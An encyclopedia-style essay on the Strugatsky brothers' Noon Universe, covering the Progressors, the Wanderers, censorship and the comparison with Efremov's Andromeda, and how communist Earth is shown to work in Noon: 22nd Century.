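# Communist Earth and the Progressors in the Strugatskys' Noon Universe

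## The Strugatsky brothers and their future history

The Noon Universe is the shared future setting of a loose group of novels and stories that the Soviet writers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky published between 1961 and 1986. It is named after an early book in the group, *Noon: 22nd Century*. Communism has won on Earth, nobody goes short of anything, and people travel between the stars almost instantly. On many planets they find other human beings living under feudal lords or dictators, and in one case alongside something very like concentration camps. People from Earth have to decide what to do about it, and in several of the novels they go in under cover and try to help.

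For more than twenty years, the Strugatsky brothers returned to the question of whether a society that believes it knows better may secretly steer another. They did not make the question easier by giving Earth bad motives. Šindelář (2011), their Czech translator, points out in *Братья Стругацкие* that nobody in this galaxy builds empires. People often accuse real missionaries and aid workers of coming for profit or influence, but that accusation doesn't fit the Strugatskys' Earth. Šindelář finds a harder worry as early as the 1962 novel *Escape Attempt*: whether any group, however humane and well equipped, has the right to shape a whole civilization, and whether the people so shaped would still be people or only puppets. In the later novels, humans begin to suspect that somebody far more advanced is doing to Earth what Earth has been doing to others.

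### A translator and an astronomer

Arkady (1925–1991) was a translator from Japanese and Boris (1933–2012) an astronomer. Their family was living in Leningrad when the German army besieged it. Arkady got out with his father in January 1942, but his father died when they reached Vologda. Boris, who was eight, stayed in the city with their mother. The army drafted Arkady in 1943 and later trained him in Japanese and English at its institute of foreign languages in Moscow. He served as an interpreter until 1955, spending much of that time in the Far East. His work involved classified documents and the interrogation of prisoners of war, which may have been of some use when he wrote about secret agents. After the army he became an editor in Moscow. Boris studied stellar astronomy at Leningrad University, worked at the Pulkovo Observatory and began writing full time in 1966.

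The Strugatsky brothers started, by their own account, with a bet. In a 1988 interview with the critic Vladimir Gopman, published in English as Gopman (1991), *Science Fiction Teaches the Civic Virtues*, Arkady said that in 1958 they were making fun of a feeble science fiction book when someone dared them to do better, so they wrote *The Land of Crimson Clouds*. The date is doubtful, since they seem to have begun the book in 1957. Kajtoch (2012), *Communists in space*, quotes another interview in which Arkady said he could not separate truth from invention in the story.

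Arkady denied the readers' theory that he, the linguist, supplied the style and Boris, the scientist, the ideas. Šindelář suspects that the part about style is partly true, because the books Boris wrote alone after 1991 read differently.

Who contributed what has some bearing on the evidence, because the fullest account of what the brothers meant comes from Boris alone. He wrote his memoir, *Comments on the Past*, in 1997 and 1998 as a set of prefaces to a collected edition. By then Arkady was dead, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Boris had spent years rethinking their joint career in more liberal terms. Some of the decisions he described were thirty-five years old. The memoir is a very good source for how the books came about, but a weaker one for what both men believed in 1962.

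### The thaw and the promise of 1961

The brothers began to publish during the thaw, the period of relative openness after Stalin's death in 1953. In the interview with Gopman, Arkady named three events that changed Soviet science fiction: the Twentieth Party Congress of 1956, at which Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin; the launch of the first satellite in 1957; and the publication of Ivan Efremov's communist utopia *Andromeda*. Before that, he said, the genre had kept to "close range", meaning popular science about the technical achievements of the near future. Writers who looked to the stars risked being accused of cosmopolitanism and of losing touch with Soviet life. Now they could write about a whole future society. Arkady remembered a romantic faith in the power of science, which is easy to see in the early books. In *Strugatsky Brothers*, von Geldern describes *Noon* as a "sunny exaltation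 of science".

In October 1961 the Party's Twenty-Second Congress adopted a new programme, the first since 1919, which promised "communism in the main" by 1980. Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger show in *Building communism by numbers* that its drafters set targets per head for food, housing and consumer goods, and also planned the length of the working day. Soviet output per person was to overtake the American figure by 1970, and the housing shortage was to end by 1980. Fokin and colleagues trace the targets back to drafts from Stalin's time, and disagree with the usual view among historians that the programme was an outburst of Khrushchev's optimism. They read it as a kind of contract that citizens could check and that the leadership could not revise without admitting failure.

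Foreign observers were less impressed. Time's *Communists* noted that after forty years, decent housing was still promised only for the distant future, and that Khrushchev had passed over several of Lenin's more radical aims, including abolishing money.

The Strugatskys' Earth has abolished money, but the brothers had finished most of the work on *Noon* in 1960 and did not write it to illustrate the Communist Party's 1961 programme. From 1961, anyone who described communist life was describing something the state had undertaken to deliver within a single generation, to people already alive. This presumably helped such books into print, but it also meant that a critic could take any flaw in the description as a comment on the plan.

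The brothers were mostly interested in what came after the Party's targets were met. Šindelář quotes a passage from their story "Moby Dick" (1962) in which all ten billion people on Earth are communists. The old communist goal of plenty, with beauty of body and spirit, is no longer a goal in this passage because it has been achieved, and people now have other aims. In the brothers' future history, one of these aims is to help other planets reach the same condition.

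### The novels

Šindelář counts fourteen novels and stories in the cycle, set between the end of the twentieth century and the beginning of the twenty-third. Eight of them deal most directly with Earth's communism and its interventions.

| Novel | Published | Date of the action | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Noon: 22nd Century* | 1962 (enlarged 1967) | mostly 22nd century | Earth, Mars and other planets |
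| *Escape Attempt* | 1962 | 22nd century | Saula |
| *Far Rainbow* | 1963 | 22nd century | Rainbow, a planet of scientists |
| *Hard to Be a God* | 1964 | 22nd century | an unnamed planet, chiefly the kingdom of Arkanar |
| *The Inhabited Island* | 1969 | 22nd century | Saraksh |
| *The Kid from Hell* | 1974 | about 2177 | Giganda and Earth |
| *Beetle in the Anthill* | 1980 | 2178 | Earth, with episodes elsewhere |
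| *The Waves Extinguish the Wind* | 1986 | 2190s, recalled in the 23rd century | Earth |

Most of the publication years come from Šindelář, and magazines sometimes printed a text earlier; a first version of *Noon* appeared in 1961. The dates of the action are rougher. The main narrative of *Beetle in the Anthill* opens under the heading 1 June '78, meaning 2178, but for the novels of the 1960s the century is about all the table can safely give.

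That vagueness comes from the way the cycle grew. At first the brothers reused characters and places from earlier work when it was convenient, without planning a shared universe. Only later did they write books that deliberately picked up earlier threads. Šindelář calls the links between the works fairly loose. The hero of one book may get a passing mention in another, and some stories stand entirely on their own. The best example of what this method could produce is Maxim Kammerer, who first appears as a young man stranded on Saraksh in *The Inhabited Island*, returns as an investigator in *Beetle in the Anthill*, and narrates *The Waves Extinguish the Wind* as an old man. Leonid Gorbovsky, a spaceship captain in the early stories, is still alive in the last book to give his verdict on intervention as a whole.

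The eight novels don't describe a single, fixed political system. Earth is open and cheerful in *Noon*, but by *Beetle in the Anthill* it has a secret service that keeps things from the public. A reader can take this as history inside the fiction, in which a utopia that interferes on other planets gradually acquires secrets at home. The change can also be explained by the lives of two Soviet writers who at thirty believed in an Earth without a secret service and later found that they couldn't. The second explanation is surely part of the truth. But the brothers kept the same characters and let them remember their pasts, so the first reading is also fair, and it is more interesting for the question of intervention.

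The cycle also lacks an ending. The brothers were planning a further novel, *White Ferz* (the title is a Russian name for the white queen in chess), which would have sent Kammerer into the ruling elite of an empire on Saraksh and resolved several unfinished storylines. Arkady died in October 1991, and Boris could not bring himself to write it alone.

### Progressors, Wanderers and COMCON-2

A Progressor is an agent from Earth who works undercover in a less developed human society to speed up or correct its development. Some Progressors rescue scholars and artists from persecution, and others help to bring down governments. Šindelář notes that Earth does this only among humans and limits itself to diplomacy with non-humanoid species. The practice is called Progressorship, whoever carries it out.

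The phrase "whoever carries it out" is there because of the Wanderers, a very advanced alien civilization that nobody has met. Humans know them by abandoned cities, artificial satellites and other traces, and suspect them of steering other species, perhaps including our own. Gopman, citing the Wanderers, asked Arkady why he disliked aliens so much. Arkady replied that he and Boris had never needed alien intelligence for its own sake. They put it in a book only to show readers that "we can't put our hope in them" and have to rely on ourselves. He was making a moral point and did not address whether the Wanderers mean well.

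COMCON-2 is the secret service that guards Earth against dangers from science and alien powers. It is separate from COMCON, the Commission for Contacts, which handles Earth's ordinary relations with other civilizations.

The word "Progressor" came late. It first appears in *Beetle in the Anthill*, by which time the brothers had been writing about the activity for the better part of two decades. Critics generally trace the idea to *Escape Attempt*, where three travellers from Earth stumble on a brutal despotism and want to do something about it. Таран (2011), in *Уходящая Атлантида братьев Стругацких*, treats that book and *Hard to Be a God* together as the point at which the bright world of tomorrow runs into a conflict that its ethics cannot resolve. (The second of them became so popular, the same article mentions, that the cosmonaut Georgy Grechko took a copy on his first space flight.)

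Boris Strugatsky objected to applying the word "Progressor" retroactively. According to Šindelář, he said that Rumata, the hero of *Hard to Be a God*, was never a Progressor, because the notion did not exist in Rumata's day. Rumata was an observer who broke the rules for observers. Šindelář records the objection in a footnote but still discusses Rumata under the heading of Progressorship, as nearly everyone does.

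This is harmless for most purposes, since Rumata does work under cover and does try to save people, but it matters when somebody cites the novel as evidence. Rumata's superiors forbid him to use force, and he finally uses it. The bloodshed counts against intervention if he is a Progressor, but if he is an observer, a reader could just as well conclude that the order to stand by and watch failed because no decent person could have obeyed it. *Escape Attempt* needs similar care because its travellers have neither training nor a mission. Only the last three novels in the table date from when the brothers thought of Progressors as a profession, or were close to doing so.

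### What censorship does to the evidence

Soviet editors and censors had to approve everything in the table, and conditions got worse over time. Gopman dates the first ideological attacks to 1964, the year of *Hard to Be a God*, when hostile reviewers began to accuse the Strugatskys of slandering Soviet life. Around 1972 an émigré press in the West published their novel *The Ugly Swans*. The brothers printed a protest in a Moscow newspaper, but publishers still blacklisted them. Arkady compared the seventies to living "under a woolen quilt", where you could shout and nobody would hear. *The Ugly Swans* did not appear in a Soviet magazine until 1987. Even Boris's memoir had light cuts when it was first published in 2003.

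Editions can differ, especially those of *The Inhabited Island*, in which the censors demanded changes, so anyone basing an argument on a name or a single phrase needs to specify the edition. Censorship also means that what the novels leave out is weak evidence of what the brothers believed. If no character in a 1969 novel wonders whether communism is the right destination for every planet, the brothers may not have doubted it, or they may have known that no editor would publish the doubt.

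It seems safest to assume that the Strugatskys meant their utopia, at least as a hope, and also meant their criticism of the Soviet system. Barrón Ruiz de la Cuesta (2024), in *Los hermanos Strugatski*, argues that the brothers used their imagined worlds to show that system's imperfections, and von Geldern says that science fiction in those years worked as "dissidence of a different sort". There is good reason, then, to read some of the foreign tyrannies in their fiction as versions of the USSR, but reading every one that way can go too far. In the mid-1980s Arkady insisted that he had never doubted communist ideals, though that might have been caution. Boris, however, wrote in 1994, when he no longer had to satisfy a censor, that humanity had not come up with anything more just or attractive than communism. Šindelář says that the brothers often described the Noon world as one in which they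 would like to live, but which was unlikely to come about in the form they had given it.

The Strugatskys left some gaps in the novels by choice, not because of censorship. When Gopman asked whether the missing explanations were deliberate, Arkady said that literature needed understatement as much as air, and that full explicitness belonged in books on the care of houseplants.

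## Efremov's Andromeda: a planned Earth and the Great Ring

Ivan Efremov's *Andromeda* leaves readers far less to guess. Efremov was a palaeontologist who had won a Stalin Prize for a treatise on fossils, and his characters explain their world to one another at length, in classrooms, on beaches and in lectures. The English edition adds a glossary. For the Strugatskys, this was the book that opened the way. Boris later compared Efremov to an icebreaker, although he thought Soviet science fiction would still have changed course without him, but later and with far more difficulty.

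Efremov put his communism a very long way off. According to Сергеев (2024), in *Homo novus в утопических проектах советских фантастов*, he first allowed three thousand years for it, then took off a thousand, and in the final version gave no date at all. When the Party promised communism by 1980, a few years after the novel came out, it was a good deal more optimistic than the country's leading utopian. Efremov's son remembered that his father could have had a Lenin Prize if he had put a statue of Lenin in one of the novel's squares, and that he refused. (The Strugatskys did put one into an early edition of *Noon*, and took it out again in 1967.)

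### A government drawn in the sand

This Earth has no money and no state in the usual sense. The clearest account of what replaces them comes when Veda Kong, a historian, visits a school in Ireland and meets some boys building a boat with axes. One of them admires the great leaders of the past and asks which governing body is the most important. She warns him that this is a dangerous habit, then draws the whole system in the sand with a stick.

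She puts the Economic Council in the middle, with lines running to four academies that advise it. Three of them study productive forces, statistics and forecasting, and the psychology and physiology of labour. The fourth, the Academy of Sorrow and Joy, takes a census of how happy people are at each age and compares the results with earlier periods of history. If happiness declines, the councils try to correct it, so the planners have a target besides output. A society counts as developing well only when joy at least balances sorrow, though none of the boys asks whether one person's joy can make up for another's grief.

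Veda then compares her drawing to the human brain, so the analogy is Efremov's own. The bodies that do research and keep records correspond to the sensory centres, and the councils to the centres that connect one impression with another. The Economic Council is the chief centre of inhibition. Just as some nerve cells hold others back, it holds back anything the planet lacks the resources for.

Veda says that nobody is in charge, since each council leads in the sense that the others cannot act without it. Сергеев takes this scene as evidence that Efremov was offering an alternative to Stalinism, and the scene is hard to read otherwise. But the boy objects that nobody can undertake anything big without the Economic Council, and Veda has to agree. A body that can refuse resources to any large project has something close to a veto. Her answer leaves out who sits on the council and how anyone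 could remove them.

Machines have only a modest part in all this. Veda says that people once called the interplay of such forces cybernetics and, out of ignorance, tried to reduce it to the working of a machine. The remark was topical. Tereshchenko (2024), in *Tropes of Alterity in Soviet and Polish Science Fiction (1957-1992)*, writes that Soviet ideology demonised cybernetics under Stalin and embraced it during the thaw, which was just beginning when Efremov wrote. His characters use calculating machines freely. Automatic controls steer starships around meteoroids because human nerves are too slow, and one official on Earth is called the Director of the Electronic Memory Machines. A teacher in the Irish school likens automated industry to the body's reflexes, which leave the mind free for science.

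### Work and upbringing

People often change their work, sometimes drastically. Dar Veter gives up his post as Director of the Outer Stations, where he was in charge of Earth's communications with other worlds, and a young clerk at an employment bureau finds him a job as a mechanic in an undersea titanium mine in South America. The heat and pressure are so exhausting that he falls asleep over his mathematics, but he feels better for it and stays for a second term. Then he hears a symphony about the cosmos, realises what he has been missing, and rings the bureau again. People live to 170, so they have time to change careers, and most can fit in higher courses in five or six fields.

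Children grow up in schools, away from their parents. They attend nurseries from ages one to four, then go through three stages of four years each. Each stage has its own living quarters and is taught at a new school in a different part of the planet. Rhea, the seventeen-year-old daughter of a psychiatrist called Evda Nal, has been helping to bring up a younger child, who has just been promoted and sent far away. She asks her mother why they have to keep moving. Evda replies that uniform surroundings dull the mind and make teaching less efficient. It is an odd answer to give a sad girl, but Rhea accepts it.

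At seventeen the pupils begin three years of practical tasks among adults, known as the Labours of Hercules, followed by two years of higher education. In a stern speech, Evda tells the school leavers that humanity had to choose between discipline and extinction, that the "I" is man's most dangerous enemy, and that every badly brought up person is a reproach to the whole community. The Strugatskys' Earth also relies on boarding schools to raise people who need no police, though its teachers are much less solemn.

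### The experiment in Tibet

Efremov tests the system with Mven Mas, a man it has brought up very well. He succeeds Dar Veter at the Outer Stations and cannot bear the distances in space. Sending a question to one of the galaxies he studies and receiving an answer would take sixty-four million years. Even the planet he dreams of, whose red-skinned inhabitants he has seen in a transmission, is nearly three hundred light years away. The physicist Ren Boz believes that gravity can pass through a neutral state into its opposite, and that a strong enough field would bring any point in the universe within reach. The two men decide to test this idea without the Council's permission.

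They have eight days between scheduled transmissions. Volunteers rebuild an installation in Tibet, and four observers on a space station, Satellite 57, agree to risk their lives. Mven Mas arranges power from the stations, including reserves in Antarctica, Chukotka and Labrador. In Veda's drawing, the Economic Council exists to stop this kind of project, but it never gets the chance, apparently because Mven Mas already holds the office that normally requests the planet's energy.

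The experiment destroys the satellite and kills four scientists. Ren Boz barely survives. (Tereshchenko has him die in his plot summary, though a passage he quotes later says otherwise, so his retellings need some care.)

Mven Mas worried beforehand about a precedent. Thirty-two years earlier, the mathematician Bet Lon had made objects disappear and concluded that they had gone into a parallel dimension. An academy found an error in his calculations and explained the effect differently. He carried on with young volunteers anyway, and twelve of them vanished for good. At his trial he showed that they had consented and that he sincerely believed they were alive. The court still exiled him, and he spent ten years on Mercury.

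Bet Lon then went to live on the Island of Oblivion, out of resentment. People go there to hide from society or live as their ancestors did. They aren't prisoners, and the rest of the world looks after them to some extent. Rhea, for example, plans to start her Labours there as a nurse. A society that asks for so much self-discipline needs such an exit, and Efremov deserves credit for providing one. After the disaster, Mven Mas goes to the Island of his own accord. When he returns, he asks Bet Lon to come back with him. Сергеев compares this to the early Christian theologian Origen's teaching that all sinners will be saved in the end.

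At the hearing before the Astronautical Council, the astronomer Pur Hiss says that he and a group of colleagues condemn Mven Mas. He accuses Mven Mas of wanting immortal glory and of acting in secret because he was afraid of a refusal. Evda Nal answers that only people of the distant past talked about motives like that, and the Council clears Mven Mas.

Critics disagree about what Efremov meant by this. To Сергеев, Pur Hiss sounds like someone making a Soviet public denunciation, and the scene shows a society in which informers no longer succeed. Tereshchenko thinks Efremov gave the only serious criticism to an unpleasant man so that nobody would have to answer it, and that the assembly excuses its leader because his goals were good. Сергеев is surely right about the tone. But half of what Pur Hiss says is true, and Mven Mas knew it. On the eve of the experiment, he had sensed a "flavour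 of cowardly secrecy" about it.

It also isn't obvious why Bet Lon gets ten years on Mercury while Mven Mas is acquitted. Both used volunteers and believed in what they were doing. Bet Lon killed more people and continued after other scientists had shown him his mistake, which must be part of the reason. But Efremov seems to care most that Mven Mas blames himself.

### Bulls

He does so by asking whether he is a "bull". Efremov uses the word for strong, energetic people who care only about their own needs and are indifferent to the suffering of others. In the past such people claimed that only they knew the truth, and felt entitled to stamp out every other way of thinking and living. The people of the future fear them more than anyone and have learned to distrust all absolute opinions.

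A bull can be very gifted, like Bet Lon, whose powerful mind has outgrown his moral sense. On a walk near his mine, Dar Veter reflects that outstanding individuals often have the strongest egoism, a survival instinct left over from primitive life. It follows that upbringing might cure it, but fine-sounding moral rules will not. That explains the severity of the schools, which are this Earth's main defence against bulls. Even so, this Earth has produced a bull, or something close to one, and put him in charge of the Outer Stations.

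Tereshchenko quotes the émigré critic Leonid Geller, who saw the bull as a political symbol, and suggests that Efremov was describing the Stalinist leader he dared not attack openly. Other critics, notably Elana Gomel, read the bulls as an inferior kind of human. Tereshchenko's view fits the passage better, because Mven Mas is one of the best people on the planet and the question would not trouble him if bulls were a lower breed.

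### The Great Ring

Earth belongs to the Great Ring (the Great Circle in the English translation), a network of civilizations linked by radio. They send one another accounts of their science, technology and art, and pass on messages from more distant worlds. Communication is very slow. A warning about stars so heavy that light cannot leave them takes four hundred years to reach one of Earth's neighbours, which relays it. One intelligible message has been travelling for more than nine thousand years. Efremov presents the Ring as a victory over the shortness of life, because a thought sent through it goes on long after the thinker is dead.

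Members of the Great Ring can share what they know, and the others use it as best they can. Their non-interference is not only a matter of principle, since no member could run another planet's affairs with a delay of centuries.

The opening chapters show the Ring's limits. The planet Zirda has been silent for more than seventy years, and Earth, as the nearest member, must find out why. After years of travel, the crew of the starship *Tantra* find raised radioactivity and the rusting ruins of cities covered in black flowers. The ship's biologist concludes that the inhabitants killed themselves. Earth can only explain the catastrophe to the other members.

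Earth also receives messages from the crowded centre of the galaxy, and one of its academies has tried and failed for eight hundred years to decipher them. Mven Mas imagines civilizations there that rearrange whole planetary systems to suit themselves. They are the novel's closest equivalent to the Strugatskys' Wanderers, but he finds them thrilling, and nobody on Earth is suspicious of them.

### Force on Tormance

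In *The Hour of the Bull*, which Efremov finished in 1968, physicists have solved the problem of long-distance travel, and interference becomes a practical question. An expedition from Earth reaches the planet Tormance, whose people descend from refugees who fled Earth two thousand years earlier. The inhabitants have ruined their environment and live under a dictatorship that sorts them into a long-lived educated class and a class of labourers whom it puts to death young.

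The rulers don't want visitors. Fai Rodis, the head of the expedition, forces them to accept a landing by threatening to destroy their capital or drug the population. She is bluffing, and she remembers the threat with embarrassment when later asked whether she always keeps to the truth. It also splits her crew almost in half. In her defence, quoted by Tereshchenko, she admits that she did wrong. She says it is criminal to impose ready-made recipes by force, but "no less criminal" to watch coldly while millions suffer.

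On the planet, the visitors mostly teach. One of them, Sol Sain, argues that they must not use force or present themselves as messengers of a higher world. If the trouble is ignorance, Sain says, they should be doctors for the Tormansians' eyes. They offer to heal and train a local dissident, the engineer Tael, who would return to his people a different man in two or three months. He declines because he doesn't believe he could stay healthy on a sick planet. His own plan is harsher than anything the visitors propose. He wants thousands of officials and their executioners killed in secret, until high office no longer attracts scoundrels. Fai Rodis and three of her companions die on the planet, and another crew member stays behind with a Tormansian woman. A hundred and thirty years later, news reaches Earth that Tormansian society is changing.

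Efremov suffered for the book. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, accused it of slandering Soviet reality. Sergeev reports that the editor of the magazine *Molodaya Gvardiya* lost his job and that the press could not mention the novel, although public libraries apparently kept it.

Tereshchenko gives one part of his discussion the heading "For Efremov, violence is just". His argument runs roughly as follows. The bull and the hero both break the rules and take risks with other people's lives. What separates them is that the hero has a society behind him, which supplies the equipment and afterwards accepts his reasons. Take these away and he is a bull. Tereshchenko borrows the Strugatskys' word for such heroes, knowing that it is an anachronism, and asks whether a Progressor is simply a bull who examines himself. (His wider thesis concerns how science fiction taught Soviet readers to live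 with what they could not control.)

The heading is too strong. Part of the evidence for it is Tael's speech about vengeance, but Tael is a Tormansian who insists that his people must find their own methods instead of copying Earth's. Another passage, from Efremov's novel *The Razor's Edge*, describes the strong helping the weak to rise and doesn't mention force. Tereshchenko also holds that *The Hour of the Bull* shows that it is an inadequate solution for a superior world to reform a backward one, which is hard to reconcile with the heading.

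The comparison with the bull is better, because Fai Rodis also says in her defence that fanatics and paranoiacs have always interfered in the lives of nations, but that her own world put an end to such errors long ago. She is claiming that she can trust her judgement because of where she comes from, and any bull would say the same of himself. Unlike a bull, she feels guilty and lets her crew argue with her. That is a real difference, though it might not reassure the people in the capital she threatened.

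Efremov's Earth does not fully trust its own people either, and keeps an elaborate system of psychological supervision. On Tormance, a crew member named Chedi comes to understand that the system exists because someone who craves power can always turn up, even in a kind and unsuspecting society.

The publication dates are only partly consistent with the idea that the Progressor derives from the bull. The Strugatskys could have taken the idea of the bull from *Andromeda*. But Fai Rodis cannot have influenced *Escape Attempt* or *Hard to Be a God*, which were in print years before *The Hour of the Bull*. If there was any influence between the stories of intervention, it may well have run from the Strugatskys to Efremov, the older writer.

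### What the Strugatskys kept and what they refused

The Strugatskys took from *Andromeda* the setting of a distant communist future, with its councils of experts, its faith in teachers and its scientists who put other people in danger. They left out the Great Ring. In their universe, space travel is fast from the start, and Earth seldom finds an equal with knowledge to exchange.

The Strugatskys also could not believe in Efremov's characters. Much later, in a passage that Сергеев quotes, Boris wrote that they were people of a kind that had never existed. We might all become like them after many centuries, but they were "models of people, ideal schemes". The brothers preferred to fill the future with the best of their own contemporaries, the people they would have liked to work with. This was partly because their future is set in the twenty-second century, much earlier than Efremov's, so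 its inhabitants have had less time to improve.

In 1969, when his relations with the Strugatskys had cooled, Efremov complained in print that they gave their heroes the virtues, passions and faults of people today and moved them artificially into the remotest future. He said this was easy to do, and wrong. He believed that communism takes thousands of years of patient training, and if so, the people living under it could not be much like a cheerful Leningrad astronomer of his own day.

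The brothers' choice had a drawback that Efremov did not mention. In a 1963 letter to Boris, Arkady wrote that for both of them communism was a "brotherhood of the intelligentsia", not of "stinking gardeners". He added that nobody could build it on people like Matryona, the poor and selfless old villager in a recent story by Alexander Solzhenitsyn. Arkady may have been showing off in a private letter. Still, his view contrasts with *Andromeda*, in which the former head of Earth's space communications works happily in a mine. *Hard to Be a God*, published the year after the letter, is set on a planet with very few intellectuals and a great many people like Matryona.

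## How communist Earth works in Noon: 22nd Century

*Noon: 22nd Century* is a chain of short stories, twenty in the 1967 edition, with shared characters. No character sketches out the government in the sand, as Veda Kong does in Ivan Yefremov's *Andromeda*, so readers have to piece the society together from what people eat, grumble about and do all day. In a preface, the Strugatsky brothers ask readers to take it as a world in which the two would like to live, not as a prediction. They write that the kind of people they know and love are still fewer today than one would wish, but are the great majority in the imagined world.

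As far as the Strugatskys explained how such people came to make up nearly everyone, their answer was education. The rest of the society depends on it more than the stories' cheerful tone suggests.

### Two men with nothing to do

In November 2017 the spaceship *Taimyr* sets off towards the constellation Lyra to test flight close to the speed of light. Four years later a commission concludes that the crew of six are dead, but the ship has slipped a century forward in time. It reappears near Earth in 2119 and blunders through the traffic until rescue robots bring it down. Two of the crew, the navigator Sergei Kondratyev and the doctor Evgeny Slavin, have survived.

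Both are out of date. Slavin sees what medicine can now do, decides he is no longer much of a doctor, and takes up writing. Kondratyev has a harder time. His doctors mend his broken spine but forbid him to leave the planet, and the new starships run on physics he doubts he will ever master. He has a pleasant house with a garden and knows he could have another like it anywhere on Earth, but he is miserable. He spends a morning at the Small Informatorium, a public information service, looking for a profession, and then wonders how to fill the rest of the day.

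Kondratyev gets help from Leonid Gorbovsky, who turns up uninvited, asks whether he may lie down on the couch, and chats about mattresses. Gorbovsky has evidently come to prepare him for a visit from his friend Zvantsev, an oceanographer, who offers Kondratyev a job herding whales. Kondratyev leaves for the training school in Vladivostok straight after lunch.

Efremov's Earth has an employment bureau for such cases, whereas in Noon: 22nd Century the doctor who treated Kondratyev mentioned him to a friend. This is kind to a lonely man, but a planet of ten billion people can hardly fill its vacancies through personal introductions. Zvantsev says his organisation is always short of staff, particularly now that so many have left for Venus, and the story doesn't explain why Kondratyev had not come across the vacancy at the Informatorium.

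### Supply without prices

Kondratyev gets food by tapping a code into a panel, and the dish arrives behind a hatch. Outside the city he sees driverless lorries and then the Yellow Factory, a vast sealed pit of flame and coloured smoke where spindly machines work. He concludes that there is nothing for him to do there. Slavin's neighbour Yura, a sanitation engineer, explains that the little robots tidying everybody's gardens run on rubbish and dead leaves and freshen the air, and he asks who would want to collect rubbish.

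Slavin lives outside the area that the food line serves, and he wants to eat supper at home instead of at the café. He finds an advertisement for a kitchen machine made in Krasnoyarsk. His wife Sheila, a linguist, explains that such machines are for canteens and remote camps. She says that they can of course have one, but that it would be sheer self-indulgence. He orders it anyway, pointing out that nobody will be worse off, and a helicopter leaves a yellow crate by the porch early the next morning. The machine turns meat and potatoes into stinking red sheets and loses a loaf of bread. Slavin goes next door for help and finds Yura sitting among the parts of a new washing machine that has ruined his trousers. The delivery service has evidently mixed up the two orders.

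This is the most detailed account of the economy in the book. Anyone can order what a factory makes without paying, and people order only what they need because they would feel foolish asking for more. That could well work for kitchen machines, if robots make them with hardly any labour. But this system doesn't determine how many the Krasnoyarsk factory should build, or who goes without when something is scarce.

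Some things are scarce even on communist Earth. On the veranda of a roadside café, Kondratyev meets volunteers who have been waiting three days for a ship to Venus. That afternoon they were offered twelve places on a food tanker, but while they were drawing lots, a group of very large men from Vorkuta boarded instead. Gorbovsky later mentions that research starships are all ferrying volunteers, and that some people say his favourite work, looking for traces of alien visitors, will never be worth the fuel. Somebody therefore has to decide how to divide ships between Venus and research. Slavin has met the secretary of the Economic Council of North-West Asia, who presumably knows how this is done, but he reports only that the man is very clever and has red hair. The Strugatskys assumed that planning works, and the shortage in *Far Rainbow* makes that assumption harder still to accept.

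### The World Council

Teachers and doctors make up sixty per cent of the World Council, Earth's highest coordinating body. These are the most respected professions, and there are never enough teachers, while spacemen are plentiful. In a chapter about a school, four boys who dream of conquering galaxies are appalled to learn this from a television lesson on economics.

The book shows one of the Council's decisions from the beginning. Scientists working on Venus submit a plan to distil the planet's atmosphere so that more people can settle there. The Council considers and approves the plan, then publishes an appeal. People volunteer to go, and nobody is forced to. But the book leaves out how people join the Council, how it votes, and what a minority can do about a decision it thinks is wrong.

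Elena Zavadskaya, one of the volunteers at the café, sits on the Council and opposes the colony on Venus. Its twenty thousand people supply Earth with 17% of its energy and 85% of its rare metals, and go for months without seeing a blue sky. She thinks other planets should be left to automatic factories, and is flying out to study the conditions and do whatever is necessary to end the colony. Ivan Moskvichev, who shares her table, works on Venus and wants to turn it into a second Earth. He knows her plans but says nothing, because she is also a rare kind of surgeon and the colonists need her. Kondratyev, who has agreed with everyone else too, finds her argument unanswerable and goes outside. The chapter ends with the dispute unresolved.

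A government made up largely of doctors and teachers is appealing because their job is to look after people. But they may also be used to deciding what is good for those who know less than they do, since patients and pupils don't vote on diagnoses or syllabuses.

The book offers even less on quarrels between individuals. The chapters on everyday life have no police, courts or prisons. The closest *Noon* comes to a theory of law is probably an incident on Slavin's way back to Earth, when he smashed an enormous telescope without noticing. Slavin says the head of the observatory almost hit him but was too well brought up to do it. When the man learned that Slavin wasn't a pilot, he invited him to help rebuild the telescope.

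### Work and parasites

Nobody in *Noon* works for wages. In a talk of 1962, which the encyclopaedia article *Strugatsky's high theory of upbringing* summarises, the brothers argued that human beings by nature live in order to think and to learn. They also held that this hunger grows with feeding, so people who have everything they need will not stagnate. (Material wants can be kept growing too, as Herbert Marcuse was arguing in the same decade, so the contrast is less clean than they thought.)

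Outside the café, a tired-sounding man in the dark gives Kondratyev a less comfortable account. He says the point of existence is to spend energy in a way that is interesting to oneself and useful to others, and that this has become difficult on Earth. Researchers, teachers and artists have plenty to do, but there is too little room for engineers and machine operators. The automation that made wages unnecessary has also eliminated much of the work. The man says engineers and operators need to build whole worlds, Venus today and Mars tomorrow, and he thinks this is why humanity is expanding through space.

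If he is right, Earth has a motive other than greed or charity for going to other planets, which is relevant when it finds people living on them. One of the volunteers, a young meteorologist, talks of humanity's great mission and the "burden of the Earthling", though Kondratyev suspects he is joking. The phrase sounds like Kipling's "white man's burden".

People who cannot find satisfying work suffer. Pol Gnedykh, one of the four schoolboys, goes through four professions in ten years as an adult. With nothing to do next, he visits an old friend on a cattle farm and asks himself why an honest, hardworking man should feel like a parasite. The word goes back to his schooldays, when the boys' teacher asked them what to call someone who hurts the weak and one of them said "parasite", because he knew no stronger word. *Strugatsky's high theory of upbringing* quotes the critic I. Vasyuchenko, who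 was troubled by the disdain in the Strugatskys' books for anyone who isn't a fighter on the front line. Pol feels that disdain for himself, and it keeps him looking for work, as the need for wages would elsewhere.

### The High Theory of Upbringing

The brothers called the education behind all this the High Theory of Upbringing, a fictional science that is supposed to produce people who need no coercion. The name does not appear in *Noon*. The phrase "theory of upbringing" appears in their fiction only in their last novel, *Burdened with Evil* (1988), and Boris used the full name in a 1996 preface.

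The idea is much older. In letters from 1948, Arkady, then twenty-three, called raising children in families "unacceptably random". He wanted closed boarding schools in the best climates, where mentors would identify each child's inclinations and sort the pupils into arts and sciences. He was thinking mainly of a future intellectual elite and less of workers, which fits his later remark about gardeners. Boris later said that a teacher should discover and develop the child's main talent and stop parents from passing on their own bad experience of life.

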